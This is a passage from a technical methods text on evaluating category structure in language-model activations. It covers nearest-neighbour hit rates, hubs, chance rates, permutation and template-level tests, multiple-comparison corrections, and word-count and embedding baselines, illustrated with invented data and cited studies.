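| Nearest-centroid accuracy | Prompts lie closest to their own category's average | 0%, leaving each prompt out of its own average |
| Silhouette score | Prompts are much closer to their own category than to the next-closest one | 0.16 (maximum 1) |
| Adjusted Rand index | Groups found without labels match the categories | 0.44, if the algorithm finds three groups |
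| Linear probe accuracy | Some weighted sum of the coordinates separates the categories | 67% at best |

The arithmetic and translation centroids are both at 5.05, where there are no arithmetic prompts. No prompt has a nearest neighbour from the wrong category, even though a centroid cosine of 1 would suggest that the model does not distinguish between the categories. When a category consists of two distant groups, its centroid does not represent either of them. The hit rate describes the neighbourhoods correctly, but it does not show that the arithmetic prompts form two separate groups.

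The hit rate equals k-nearest-neighbour accuracy when k is 1. For larger k, accuracy depends only on which category is most common among the neighbours. If four of a prompt's ten neighbours share its category and the other six come from five different categories, the prompt is classified correctly and scores 1 for accuracy, but its hit rate is 0.4.

Unlike the hit rate, the silhouette score measures the size of the separation. For each prompt, a is the average distance to the other prompts in its category, and b is the average distance to the prompts in the closest other category. The prompt's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the silhouette score is the average over all prompts. In the 60-prompt data set with noise over 4,096 dimensions, it is only about 0.02, even though the hit rate is 99%. A reader given only the silhouette score would conclude that there was almost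 no category structure, but might imagine six well-separated groups if given only the hit rate.

A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled activations which weighted sum of coordinates best predicts the category. It can predict the category well even when the hit rate is low, because it can ignore irrelevant directions. In the 50-dimensional version of the data set, the noise affects distances more than the offsets do, because a distance adds up differences in every direction. But the noise is perpendicular to the offsets, so the dot product of an activation with the offset c(g) is exactly 4 for prompts of category g and 0 for all others. A probe that had learned these directions would classify every prompt correctly, even though about three quarters of the nearest neighbours have the wrong category. A low hit rate therefore does not show that the activations lack information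 about the category.

That probe would need many more than 60 labelled prompts to find the right directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can also separate 60 training prompts perfectly almost every time, whatever their labels, so only its accuracy on new prompts is informative. The hit rate avoids this problem because it has no weights to fit. In this example, nearest-centroid accuracy is about 40%, between the hit rate and the probe's accuracy, because averaging nine prompts cancels some of the noise.

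### Neighbour overlap needs no categories

A similar measure compares the neighbour lists from two layers or two models. For each prompt, the experimenter finds the k nearest neighbours in each, counts how many appear in both lists, and divides by k, then averages over all prompts. Valeriani and colleagues use the same formula for this overlap and for the hit rate. To obtain the hit rate, they treat the labels as a second representation, in which all items of a category are neighbours of one another.

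Wolfram and Schein used the overlap between nearest-neighbour lists to compare the layers of their 24 models. With ten neighbours among 2,048 texts, random lists would share about 0.5% of their entries. The real lists shared far more, and overlap was highest between layers at the same relative depth, for example 30% of the way through each model. This held for every pair of models. When they varied the number of neighbours, k, for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the amount of overlap changed but the pattern did not, even for k = 1.

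Their check with meaningless input shows that overlap is weak evidence of why two layers have the same neighbours. They generated 2,048 strings of 100 random characters and ran the same analysis. Early and late layers of different models again shared many neighbours, mostly because they matched strings by their last few characters. For example, a string ending in "Uc" had other strings ending in "Uc" as its neighbours. If these strings had been assigned to categories at random, the hit rate would have been at chance despite the high overlap. Conversely, in a category of 100 prompts, two layers can both have a perfect hit rate and no overlap if each prompt's neighbours all come from the right category but differ between the layers.

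When Wolfram and Schein gave one model English passages from books and the other model their German translations, the models' nearest neighbours still overlapped somewhat, mainly in the middle layers, which is harder to attribute to shared wording. In another comparison, Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version had similar neighbours at every depth for web texts, but agreed much less in the later layers for prompts that contained instructions.

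*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) used overlap to compare a model's activations with its own answers. The study gave eight models 5,000 English nouns in two tasks. In the forced-choice task, the model picked the two of 16 candidates most closely related to a given noun, and 313 such trials per noun covered every other noun once. In free association, the model produced five related words for each noun, and this was repeated 126 times. Two nouns counted as similar in behaviour if they drew similar responses. The study then compared each noun's neighbours by behaviour with its neighbours by centred cosine in the hidden layers.

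For forced choice, the two lists shared 20% of their entries at k = 5 and 29% at k = 200. Part of this increase is expected by chance, because random lists of 200 out of 4,999 nouns share 4% of their entries on average, compared with 0.1% for lists of five. Free association reached 18% at most. The overlap with neighbours from the other models' activations was much higher, at 51% to 56%. These results show that a model's answers carry some information about which activations are close together. They don't show whether the nouns form categories, because the measure doesn't use categories.

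### Near-duplicate prompts

A perfect hit rate can also arise without any category structure. Suppose that the 60 prompts are really 30 pairs, such as "What is 17 + 5?" and "What is 17 + 6?", and that the pairs are scattered at random with no regard to category. Each prompt's nearest neighbour is its partner, so H(1) is 100%. With more neighbours, the rate drops quickly, because only one of them is the partner and the rest are random:

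- k = 1: 100%
- k = 3: about 43%
- k = 9: about 23%

A fall this steep is a useful warning, but a larger k won't always expose the problem. If each category consists of two templates with five prompts each, and only prompts from the same template are close together, the rate stays at 100% up to k = 4 and is still about 49% at k = 9. Excluding neighbours from the prompt's own template, one of the controls for wording discussed later, is more reliable. Similarly, if several image patches in the experiment by Marsili and colleagues came from one picture, they would count as hits under the dataset label simply because they shared that source.

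### Hubs

Some points, called hubs, appear in the neighbour lists of very many others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the rest. The average count is always k, because the lists have k places per point, but the points can share those places more or less equally. They drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and measured the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and rises when a few points have very high counts. With Euclidean distance and k = 5, the skewness was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

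This happens because some points lie slightly closer to the centre of the data than others, which puts them closer to everything else. In high dimensions, this small difference is enough to decide which points are nearest neighbours. In the invented data set, it can outweigh a shared category if the noise vectors differ in length. The expected squared distance between two arithmetic prompts is 96 + 96 = 192. If a geography prompt's noise has a squared length of 80 instead of 96, its expected squared distance from an arithmetic prompt is 8 + 96 + 80 = 184, where the 8 comes from the different offsets. On average, arithmetic prompts are closer to this geography prompt than to each other. If the noise is normally distributed over 50 dimensions, about one prompt in five has noise that short.

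Cosine similarity doesn't solve this while the common mean is present. The geography prompt's cosine with an arithmetic prompt is about 0.521, just above the 0.520 between two arithmetic prompts. This is because the geography prompt has shorter noise, so it points more nearly along the common mean. Subtracting the mean removes this advantage. That agrees with the one exception Radovanović and colleagues found in their simulations: cosine distance on normally distributed points centred on the origin.

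They also examined 50 real data sets, where the skewness of the counts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension. The number of directions in which the data vary therefore matters more than the length of the vector. Hubs tended to lie closer to the centre of their own cluster than to the centre of the whole data set, so they distort the hit rate less if the clusters match the categories.

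Language model activations also contain hubs. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, ran three sets of 50,000 short text fragments through five models and compared the last token's activations in the final layer. Using Euclidean distance and k = 10, they found that the number of times each fragment appeared as a neighbour was highly skewed, and that the hubs were neighbours of fragments with unrelated meanings. They recommend that anyone who compares activations this way also apply a method that reduces hubs. One such method, local scaling, rescales each distance according to how far both points are from their own neighbours.

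A single hub can distort the results for every category. If one grammar prompt were the nearest neighbour of all 59 others, the hit rate would be at least 90% for grammar and zero for the other five categories. The overall rate would be around 16%, close to chance, but the breakdown by category would wrongly suggest that the model represents grammar especially well. Counting how often each prompt appears as a nearest neighbour reveals the hub.

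*Hubs in Space* uses skewness for that purpose. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of word embeddings for descriptions of piano performances, adds the Robin Hood index, the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to go to different points for all points to appear equally often. For one embedding model, correcting for hubs lowered the index from 0.25 to 0.21. The correction also lowered the study's neighbour-based score at values of k below the neighbourhood size chosen for the correction, so reducing hubs doesn't always improve the match with the labels. Reporting the hit rate both with and without the correction is safest.

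### Choosing k and the distance

A small k tests only the immediate surroundings of each prompt and is sensitive to chance. Nielsen and colleagues point out that when many prompts are at nearly the same distance, a little noise can change which one is nearest. A larger k averages over more neighbours but is a stricter test. With noise over 4,096 dimensions, the invented data set has a hit rate of 99% for k = 1 and about 80% for k = 9, because all nine other members of the category must now be closer to the prompt than the nearest of the 50 outsiders.

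Small categories limit the maximum hit rate. A prompt in a category of ten has only nine possible matches, so H(30) can't exceed 9/30, or 30%, however well the categories separate. Valeriani and colleagues used k = 10 for proteins in families of at least ten members, so the maximum for the smallest families was 90%. For images they used k = 30 with 300 images per class, so class size didn't limit the hit rate. They report that the trend across layers was much the same for other values of k. For prompt sets with small categories, k should be less than the size of the smallest category. Reporting results for several values of k, including k = 1, also helps to reveal near-duplicates.

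The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine matters when activations differ in length or share a large mean. An uncorrected dot product is riskier than either, because an unusually long activation has a large dot product with most others and can become the nearest neighbour of many of them. If Euclidean distance and centred cosine give similar hit rates, the result probably doesn't depend on vector length. If the rates differ widely, the difference needs an explanation before either rate is interpreted.

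## Chance rates and significance tests

The chance rate is the hit rate that the same activations would give if the category labels carried no information, and it has an exact formula. It is harder to calculate how far a hit rate can differ from the chance rate by luck, because each prompt's result depends on the other prompts.

### The chance rate

Suppose the experimenter shuffles the labels among the N prompts and leaves the activations where they are. Each prompt keeps its nearest neighbour, but the neighbour's label is now a random draw from the N − 1 labels that the other prompts hold. If the prompt's category has n members, n − 1 of those labels match. Averaging over all prompts gives

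chance rate = sum over categories of n × (n − 1) / (N × (N − 1)).

For the invented data set, with six categories of ten prompts, the chance rate is 9/59, or 15.3%. It is below 1/6 because a prompt cannot be its own neighbour. The difference matters most in small experiments. With two prompts in each of six categories, the chance rate is 1/11, or 9.1%.

The derivation doesn't depend on where the points lie, so the formula holds for any distance measure, any number of neighbours k, and data with many hubs or near-duplicates. These factors affect how much the hit rate varies between shuffles, but not its average.

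Unequal categories raise the chance rate. If 60 prompts fall into categories of 30, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the chance rate is 29.4%, nearly double the 15.3% for six equal categories. For a prompt in a category of n, out of N prompts in total, the chance rate is (n − 1)/(N − 1), which is 49.2% for the category of 30, 15.3% for the category of 10 and 6.8% for each category of 5. If the largest category has a hit rate of 70% and all the others 10%, the overall hit rate is 40%, well above 29.4%, but almost all of the excess comes from the largest category.

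Averaging the six category rates with equal weight removes this problem. The chance value of that average is (N − C)/(C × (N − 1)) for C categories, which is 15.3% here regardless of the category sizes. The average in the example is 20%, which is much less impressive than the 40% seemed.

Ecologists studying which species grow near each other have long used a more detailed version of the hit rate, a table of each point's class against the class of its nearest neighbour. *Overall and Pairwise Segregation Tests Based on Nearest Neighbor Contingency Tables* (Ceyhan, 2008) gives the chance value for every cell of such a table. With 60 prompts, ten per category, we would expect about 1.7 (10 × 10/59) spelling prompts to have a grammar prompt as their nearest neighbour by chance. If seven do, the model places spelling prompts near grammar prompts, but the hit rate would count those seven only as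 misses.

Another remedy for unequal sizes is to draw five prompts at random from every category, find the neighbours again within this set of 30, and average the hit rate over many draws. The chance rate is then 4/29, or 13.8%. Each draw discards half of the prompts, but unequal sizes can also make a test less sensitive. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023), a review of more than 100 methods for comparing data sets, cites simulations in which tests based on nearest neighbours detected fewer real differences as the samples became more unequal. The cited work proposed cutting the larger sample to the size of the smaller one.

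### Prompts are not independent trials

If every prompt scored a hit independently with probability p = 15.3%, the standard error of the hit rate would be √(p(1 − p)/60), or 4.6 percentage points. But two prompts are often each other's nearest neighbour, and such a pair must hit or miss together. If R of the N prompts belong to mutual pairs, the variance under random labels is approximately

(1 + R/N) × p(1 − p)/N.

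The standard error is 4.6 points if no prompts are in mutual pairs, 5.7 if half are, and 6.6 if all are. This difference is large enough to change a conclusion. In the 50-dimensional version of the data set, the hit rate of 26% is 2.3 standard errors above chance using the smallest figure and 1.6 using the largest.

Ceyhan describes how the same problem affected ecology. Pielou proposed an ordinary chi-squared test for tables of neighbours in 1961, and it became popular because it was easy to compute. The test assumes independent counts, but neighbour counts are dependent, so its false-positive rate differed from the intended rate. Meagher and Burdick traced the problem mainly to mutual pairs in 1980, and Dixon derived the correct distribution in 1994.

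Prompts that share a nearest neighbour also affect one another's results. Suppose again that one grammar prompt is the nearest neighbour of all 59 others. Exactly nine of those 59 prompts share its category, however the experimenter shuffles the labels, so the overall hit rate is always 15% or 17%. But the category rates vary widely from one shuffle to the next. By Ceyhan's formula, the standard error for a single category of ten is about 10 percentage points if there are no mutual pairs or shared neighbours, 15 if all prompts are in mutual pairs, and 34 in this example.

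Hubs affect the uncertainty of the overall rate more when the categories are unequal in size. In *Sequential Change-Point Detection Based on Nearest Neighbors*, Chen (2016) gives the exact variance for two categories and any k as a weighted sum of a term for mutual neighbours and a term for shared neighbours. With 30 prompts in each category, the weight of the shared-neighbour term is close to zero. With 50 in one and 10 in the other, it is 0.47, so a few hubs can make the overall rate much less certain.

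Mutual pairs should be rare when the points vary independently in many directions. Chen (2026), in *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, proves that their share approaches zero for normally distributed data as both the sample size and the number of dimensions grow. But prompts that differ by one digit may well be each other's closest neighbours, so it is safer to count the mutual pairs or use a permutation test, which accounts for them automatically.

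### The tests of Schilling and Henze

Schilling and Henze used the hit rate H(k) for two categories to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. If they do, the samples are mixed together and a point's neighbours belong to its own sample only as often as chance predicts, so a hit rate far above chance is evidence that the distributions differ.

Henze proved that when the samples come from the same distribution, the number of hits approaches a normal distribution as the samples grow, and that this limit does not depend on what the shared distribution is. An experimenter can therefore convert the hit rate into standard errors above chance and look up the p-value without knowing how the activations are distributed. The result extends to more than two samples, so it covers experiments with six categories.

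The theory assumes that the points are independent draws from continuous distributions. Prompts written from templates are not independent, and identical prompts produce identical activations, which leaves the nearest neighbour undefined. Schilling proposed breaking such ties at random.

The test is also consistent against all alternatives, meaning that with enough data it will detect any difference between the distributions. This includes differences that arise only because one category's prompts are longer or punctuated differently. A significant result therefore shows that the two categories' prompts differ in some way, but the cause could be their wording.

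### Differences in spread

Consistency holds when the number of dimensions stays fixed and the number of prompts grows without limit. With few prompts and thousands of dimensions, a test based on the overall hit rate can fail to detect a large difference between categories.

Take 30 arithmetic prompts and 30 moral questions whose activations have the same mean. The noise has a squared length of 80 for the arithmetic prompts and 112 for the moral questions, and it is spread over so many dimensions that any two noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. The squared distances are then about

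- 160 between two arithmetic prompts
- 192 between an arithmetic prompt and a moral question
- 224 between two moral questions.

Every prompt's nearest neighbour is an arithmetic prompt, so the hit rate is 100% for arithmetic and zero for moral questions. With 30 prompts in each category, the overall rate is 50%, which is so close to the chance rate of 29/59, or 49.2%, that it hides the difference between the categories.

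Chen's 2026 paper proves a general version of this for two normally distributed samples of equal size. A small difference in location raises both samples' hit rates by the same amount. A small difference in spread moves them in opposite directions, so the changes largely cancel in the overall rate, and a test for spread has to use the difference between the two rates. In one dimension, the overall rate detects a difference in spread instead. The results on detection apply only when the number of dimensions is less than about 0.45 times the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is about six dimensions for a million observations. They therefore explain the mechanism but cannot predict how well a test works on activations with 4,096 entries.

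Other work covers small samples in many dimensions more directly. Stolte and colleagues report that several researchers have found conditions under which the power of Schilling's and Henze's test to detect a difference falls to zero as dimensions are added. In 2015, Mondal and colleagues proposed subtracting the chance rate from each sample's hit rate separately and combining the absolute or squared deviations, so that a rise in one sample cannot cancel a fall in the other. In the example, the absolute deviations are 50.8 and 49.2 points and add up to 100.

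This is another reason to report each prompt category's hit rate next to its own chance rate. But a high rate may mean only that the category's activations are less scattered than the others', as with the arithmetic prompts above. Looking at the misses helps here. If the moral questions' nearest neighbours are all arithmetic prompts, the two categories do not occupy separate regions.

*Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph* (Kanekar, 2026) shows that a test can detect smaller differences by using more neighbours, provided that the number of neighbours, k, grows more slowly than the fourth root of the sample size. That root is 2.8 for 60 prompts and 10 for 10,000, so the result offers little guidance on choosing k for a small experiment.

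If the only question is whether two categories differ at all, counting neighbours may not be the best method. In *A New Test for the Multivariate Two-Sample Problem*, Zech and Aslan compared neighbour counting with a test that uses the distances between all pairs of points. On samples of 30 to 100 points in two and four dimensions, their test detected differences more often in almost every case they tried. This advantage may not carry over to activations, because Stolte and colleagues cite a result that, in very many dimensions, the standard version of that test responds only to differences in means and total variance.

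### The permutation test

A permutation test compares the observed hit rate with the hit rates computed from the same neighbour lists after shuffling the category labels, so it needs no formula for the standard error.

1. Find every prompt's nearest neighbours and compute the hit rate with the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, which keeps the category sizes the same.
3. Recompute the hit rate from the same neighbour lists.
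4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Count the shuffles whose hit rate is at least as high as the observed one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

Adding 1 counts the true labelling as one of the possible arrangements. It also keeps the p-value from going below 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles and 0.001 for 999. If 999 shuffles give a p-value of 0.001, no shuffle reached the observed rate, but the p-value does not show how far below it they fell.

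Too few shuffles also make the significance threshold unreliable. Zech and Aslan calculated how far the true false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test could be from 5%. The 95% interval ran from 0.6% to 9.5% with 100 shuffles and from 3.6% to 6.3% with 1,000. Several thousand shuffles are usually practical, because the neighbour lists stay the same and each shuffle takes little compute.

The same shuffles provide a reference distribution for centroid cosines and for the within-minus-between score, but the centroids must be recomputed for each shuffle, and any other step that uses the labels must be repeated. For example, if the experimenter picked the 50 coordinates that best separate the true categories, they must also pick the 50 that best separate the shuffled categories each time, or the comparison will favour the true labels.

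A hit rate can also be significantly below chance. In the earlier example, with prompts to translate and to spell each of three words, every nearest neighbour came from the wrong category, although the chance rate is 2/5, or 40%. A one-sided test for high rates would miss this. The hit rate is zero because each word appears once in each category, and each prompt's nearest neighbour is the other prompt for the same word. A suitable shuffle keeps this pairing by swapping the two labels within a word. The hit rate is then zero under every arrangement, which shows that the result comes from the matched words.

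### Shuffling whole templates

Shuffling labels across individual prompts assumes that any prompt could equally well have had any other prompt's label. Prompts from the same template violate this assumption because they always share a category and usually resemble one another.

In the earlier case, each category has two templates with five prompts each, and only prompts from the same template are close together. The hit rate is 100%, even though the categories have no effect. When the experimenter shuffles the category labels across individual prompts, the rate drops to around 15%, and the p-value is the smallest the test can give. The experimenter would probably attribute this result to the categories, although the templates caused it.

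The solution is to keep the five prompts of a template together and shuffle the labels among the 12 templates. In this example, the hit rate is 100% under every arrangement, so the p-value is 1. Exchanging labels between templates with different numbers of prompts changes the category sizes, so it is simplest to write the same number of prompts for each template.

This test has far fewer arrangements. The hit rate depends only on which templates are grouped together and not on what the groups are called, so the number of distinct arrangements is the number of ways to divide 12 templates into six pairs:

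12! / (2⁶ × 6!) = 10,395.

If each category has one template, shuffling the category labels across templates only renames the groups. The hit rate never changes, so no test is possible, however many prompts each template produces.

| Categories | Templates per category | Distinct groupings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 15 | 0.067 |
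| 2 | 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 2 | 10,395 | 0.0001 |

An experiment with only two categories needs at least four templates in each to reach the conventional 5% significance level, and adding prompts to existing templates does not lower this minimum.

Shuffling whole templates makes the test valid, but the test can't detect a category effect if every prompt's nearest neighbour comes from its own template. The experimenter can exclude those neighbours and use the closest prompt from another template. Only one of the 11 other templates shares the prompt's category, so the chance rate falls to 1/11, or 9.1%. The standard error also rises. If all five prompts of a template have their nearest neighbour in the same other template, the experiment effectively has 12 observations instead of 60, and the standard error is about 8 percentage points, or 12 if the templates pair up as each other's nearest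 neighbours.

Even a valid result at the level of templates may reflect the prompts' wording rather than their task. For example, the templates of one category may all be longer than those of the others. Shuffling category labels only among prompts of similar length can reduce this problem.

### Confidence intervals

A permutation test checks whether the hit rate depends on the labels at all. A confidence interval indicates how much the hit rate might change with different prompts, and it too should be computed by varying the templates.

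The usual way to compute a 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is the bootstrap. For each category, the experimenter draws templates with replacement, as many as the category contains, then recomputes the hit rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If a template is drawn twice, its prompts have exact copies at distance zero, which would all count as hits. To avoid this, the experimenter can find the neighbours once, record each template's hit rate, and resample only those rates.

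Resampling templates is crude when each category has only two. If one arithmetic template has a hit rate of 100% and the other 20%, the resampled rate for arithmetic can only be 100%, 60% or 20%. The resulting interval is very wide, which is appropriate because two templates provide little evidence about arithmetic prompts in general.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, gives a measured example of what goes wrong when only surface details vary. The study examined how strongly the neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a small programming model, respond to 188 Python constructs, such as the for loop. Each construct had eight "cores", basic code structures that serve as templates. A generator added variable names and surrounding code to produce 90 prompts per core. When Wilam generated the whole set twice from the same cores, the two response profiles of a construct were almost identical,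 with a median cosine of 0.986.

That agreement was a misleading measure of uncertainty because both sets used the same cores, so it reflected only the variation in names and surroundings. When Wilam used it to correct other agreement figures for noise, the results exceeded 1, the maximum for perfect agreement, for about 150 of the 188 constructs. The study therefore computes its intervals by resampling the cores. These intervals were about the right width for the typical construct but still too narrow by a factor of more than 1.5 for 33 of them.

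### Searching over layers, positions and k

Researchers usually compute many hit rates. A model with 32 layers, two token positions and three values of k gives 192 of them, and the highest will look impressive even if the labels are random. For a single k and position, if the labels were random and the 32 layers were independent, the best layer would typically have a hit rate of about 25% in the invented data set, against a chance rate of 15.3%. At least one layer would be significant at the 5% level in 81% of such experiments. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the true figure is lower, but calculating it requires knowing how similar the layers are.

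The maximum-statistic correction handles this by including the search in the permutation test.

1. Shuffle the labels once and apply the same shuffled labels to all 192 combinations.
2. Record only the highest of the 192 results.
3. Repeat this for every shuffle, and compare the observed maximum with the recorded maxima.

Using the same shuffled labels for every layer and value of k preserves the similarity between layers. If all 32 layers had identical neighbours, the maximum would be no higher than a single layer's rate, and the correction would not change the p-value. It is better to convert each hit rate into standard errors above its own chance rate before taking the maximum, because otherwise the maximum would usually come from k = 1, where the hit rate varies more than at larger values of k. Any choice between raw, centred and standardised activations is also part of the search, since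 it can change the ranking of layers.

A simpler approach is to correct the individual p-values. The Bonferroni method multiplies each by the number of tests, m. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, stopping when a result exceeds 0.05. Neither method accounts for the similarity between layers, and both need many more shuffles than the maximum-statistic correction, which works with a few hundred. With 192 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/192, or about 0.00026, which takes at least 3,839 shuffles.

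Wilam's study shows how much the number of shuffles can matter. It tested whether constructs that share neurons belong to the same category, such as exception classes. For each pair among 169 constructs, Wilam measured the overlap between the neurons that respond most strongly to each, then grouped the constructs by overlap into between 2 and 32 clusters. Wilam compared each cluster's purity, the share of its members that belong to a given category, with the purity under 1,000 shuffles of the labels. Exception classes, warning classes and comprehensions (compact expressions that build a list or similar collection) each reached a purity of 1. Broader grammatical distinctions, such as the one between statements and expressions, did not emerge.

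Wilam repeated the analysis with a simpler scaling to check that this did not depend on how the activations were scaled, and reported that 38 of 189 purity tests were significant after Holm's correction. That is well above the nine or so that would be significant by chance at the 5% level without any correction.

Wilam describes the tests as seven clusterings times six categories, which makes 42 rather than 189. If the repeated analysis also used 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. Multiplying that by 189 gives 0.19, so no test could have passed, but multiplying it by 42 gives 0.042, which would pass. Either the correction covered fewer than 189 tests at a time, or the analysis used more shuffles or a different p-value formula. The seven clusterings also come from the same overlaps, so their results are not independent confirmations.

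Another test in the study used just enough random sets to be able to reach significance after correction. Wilam switched off the neurons associated with each of 16 constructs and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from switching off 320 random sets of neurons of the same size. The smallest possible p-value was 1/321, which gives 0.0498 when multiplied by 16 to correct for the number of constructs. With 318 random sets, the corrected value could not have fallen below 0.05. For the final model, eight constructs each caused more damage than all 320 random sets and passed the correction.

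### Significance and effect size

A p-value depends on both the strength of a pattern and the amount of data. Suppose an experimenter uses 6,000 prompts in six equal categories and finds a hit rate of 19%. The chance rate is 16.7% and the standard error is at most 0.7 points, so the result is more than three standard errors above chance. But 81% of the nearest neighbours still come from other categories. Conversely, with two categories and two templates in each, the test on whole templates can't give a p-value below 0.33, even if the categories separate perfectly.

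One way to express the size of the effect is to rescale the hit rate so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1:

(hit rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate).

In the invented data set, this gives 0.99 for noise over 4,096 dimensions and 0.13 for noise over 50, where the hit rate is 26%. An experiment with two categories of 30 prompts each also scores 0.13, although its hit rate of 56% looks much better.

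The rescaled value still depends on the number of prompts, even when the activations follow the same distribution. In the 50-dimensional version of the data set, the hit rate is 26% with ten prompts per category. With unlimited prompts, each would have neighbours of its own category at almost no distance, and the hit rate would approach 100% because the noise never points along the directions that separate the categories.

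When categories overlap, the hit rate approaches a fixed limit as the number of prompts grows. Suppose 70% of the prompts in a region are arithmetic and 30% are translation. With enough prompts, an arithmetic prompt has an arithmetic nearest neighbour 70% of the time and a translation prompt has a translation neighbour 30% of the time, so the hit rate in that region is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Kanekar shows that the count of neighbours from the other sample, suitably scaled, approaches the Henze–Penrose divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and does not depend on the sample size. In high-dimensional spaces, a few hundred prompts may leave the hit rate far from its limit. Hit rates from two models or two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same number of prompts in each category.

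## Baselines for wording, format and network architecture

When the hit rate is high, shuffling the category labels can rule out only the possibility that the labels are unrelated to the activations. But prompts from different categories nearly always differ in more than the task. Arithmetic prompts contain digits, translation prompts name a language, and moral questions tend to be long. If a network responded only to digits, arithmetic prompts would still be one another's neighbours, and the permutation test would give a very small p-value.

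Each rival explanation needs its own control:

| What the prompts of a category may share | Control |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Compute the same statistic from word counts |
| The general meaning of the text | Compute it from another model's sentence embeddings |
| Tokens, before any processing | Compute it from the model's input-embedding layer |
| Length | Shuffle labels only among prompts of similar length |
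| The final token | End every prompt with the same tokens |
| The form of the answer | Ask for the same kind of answer in every category |
| A template | Search for neighbours only among other templates |
| Similarity that any such network would preserve | Compute the statistic from the same architecture with random weights |

### Word counts

The usual text baseline is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It turns each prompt into a vector with one entry per word in the vocabulary. For N prompts, the entry for word w in prompt d is

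(number of times w occurs in d) × ln(N / number of prompts that contain w).

The logarithm gives rare words more weight. Among 60 prompts, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of ln 1 = 0, a word in ten gets ln 6 = 1.79, and a word in two gets ln 30 = 3.40. Software packages use slightly different versions of the formula. The experimenter then finds each prompt's nearest neighbour by the cosine between these vectors and computes the hit rate as before. The chance rate is unchanged because the prompts and labels are the same.

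This baseline can miss information that is in the text. For example, the six prompts that ask a model to translate and to spell "cat", "bread" and "river" could each be two words long, such as "Translate bread". The word "bread" occurs in two prompts and has a weight of ln 3 = 1.10, while "translate" occurs in three and has a weight of ln 2 = 0.69. The cosine is 0.72 between two prompts about the same word and 0.28 between two prompts with the same task. Every prompt's nearest neighbour therefore has the wrong task, so the hit rate is zero. Yet a classifier that checks for the word "translate" would label every prompt correctly. The safest approach is to compute a hit rate and train a classifier on the text, and to compare each with its counterpart from the activations.

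Another reason to report both is that the hit rate depends on how a vector's coordinates are scaled, and word counts and activations have quite different coordinates. The same problem arises when comparing two models. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models produce identical output scores, their final-layer activations can still differ by an invertible linear map, plus a shift if the output layer has a bias term. Such a map can stretch some directions and shrink others. That may change which prompts are nearest neighbours, but any category boundary that a linear probe can draw in one model has an equivalent in the other.

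### How much the text already gives away

The emotion classifiers in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) show how different a result can look next to different baselines. All methods used the same division of the examples into training and test sets, with ten emotions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest centroid, at a selected layer | 52.1% |
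| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 54.6% |
| Best probe, at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The best probe beats the shuffled-label baseline by 53 percentage points but beats the TF-IDF classifier by only 9, so TF-IDF achieves 83% of the probe's gain over chance. The nearest-centroid method, which is closest to the measures discussed so far, scores slightly below TF-IDF. The TF-IDF classifier learned a weight for each word, while the centroid method gives every coordinate equal weight, so the centroid method's lower score doesn't mean that layer 11 contains less information than the words.

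For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, the gap is smaller still. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes with TF-IDF by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random sycophantic response above a random ordinary one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For Gemma-3-12B's responses, TF-IDF scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion; for Llama-3.1-8B's, it scored 0.88 and 0.84. The probes scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama. The paper concludes that Gemma's sycophantic responses are recognisable from their wording and that its probe may partly rely on this wording.

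A text baseline must cover all the text the model has processed when its activation is recorded. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent. Probes predicted the decision only modestly better than TF-IDF before the model wrote out its reasoning, but much better afterwards. The paper attributes the change to information that the model adds while reasoning. But it describes the TF-IDF classifier as trained on the input text, which seems to exclude the written reasoning. If the model has just written "I should step in here", word counts that included this sentence might do as well as the probe.

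### Input embeddings and sentence embeddings

TF-IDF treats "add" and "plus" as unrelated words. The model's input-embedding layer, which assigns each token its first vector, often places such words close together. Averaging these vectors over a prompt gives a baseline that includes word similarity but not word order or context. If a later layer has a higher hit rate than this baseline, the layers in between have changed which prompts are nearest neighbours.

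The same baseline is much less informative for the last token's activation. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position depends only on the final token and, in some models, its position. If every prompt ends with a question mark, this baseline is at chance even when the categories have completely different vocabularies. Any later layer would then beat it if attention had copied in a few words from earlier positions. Experimenters who use the last token should therefore also compare their results with those from the averaged input embeddings.

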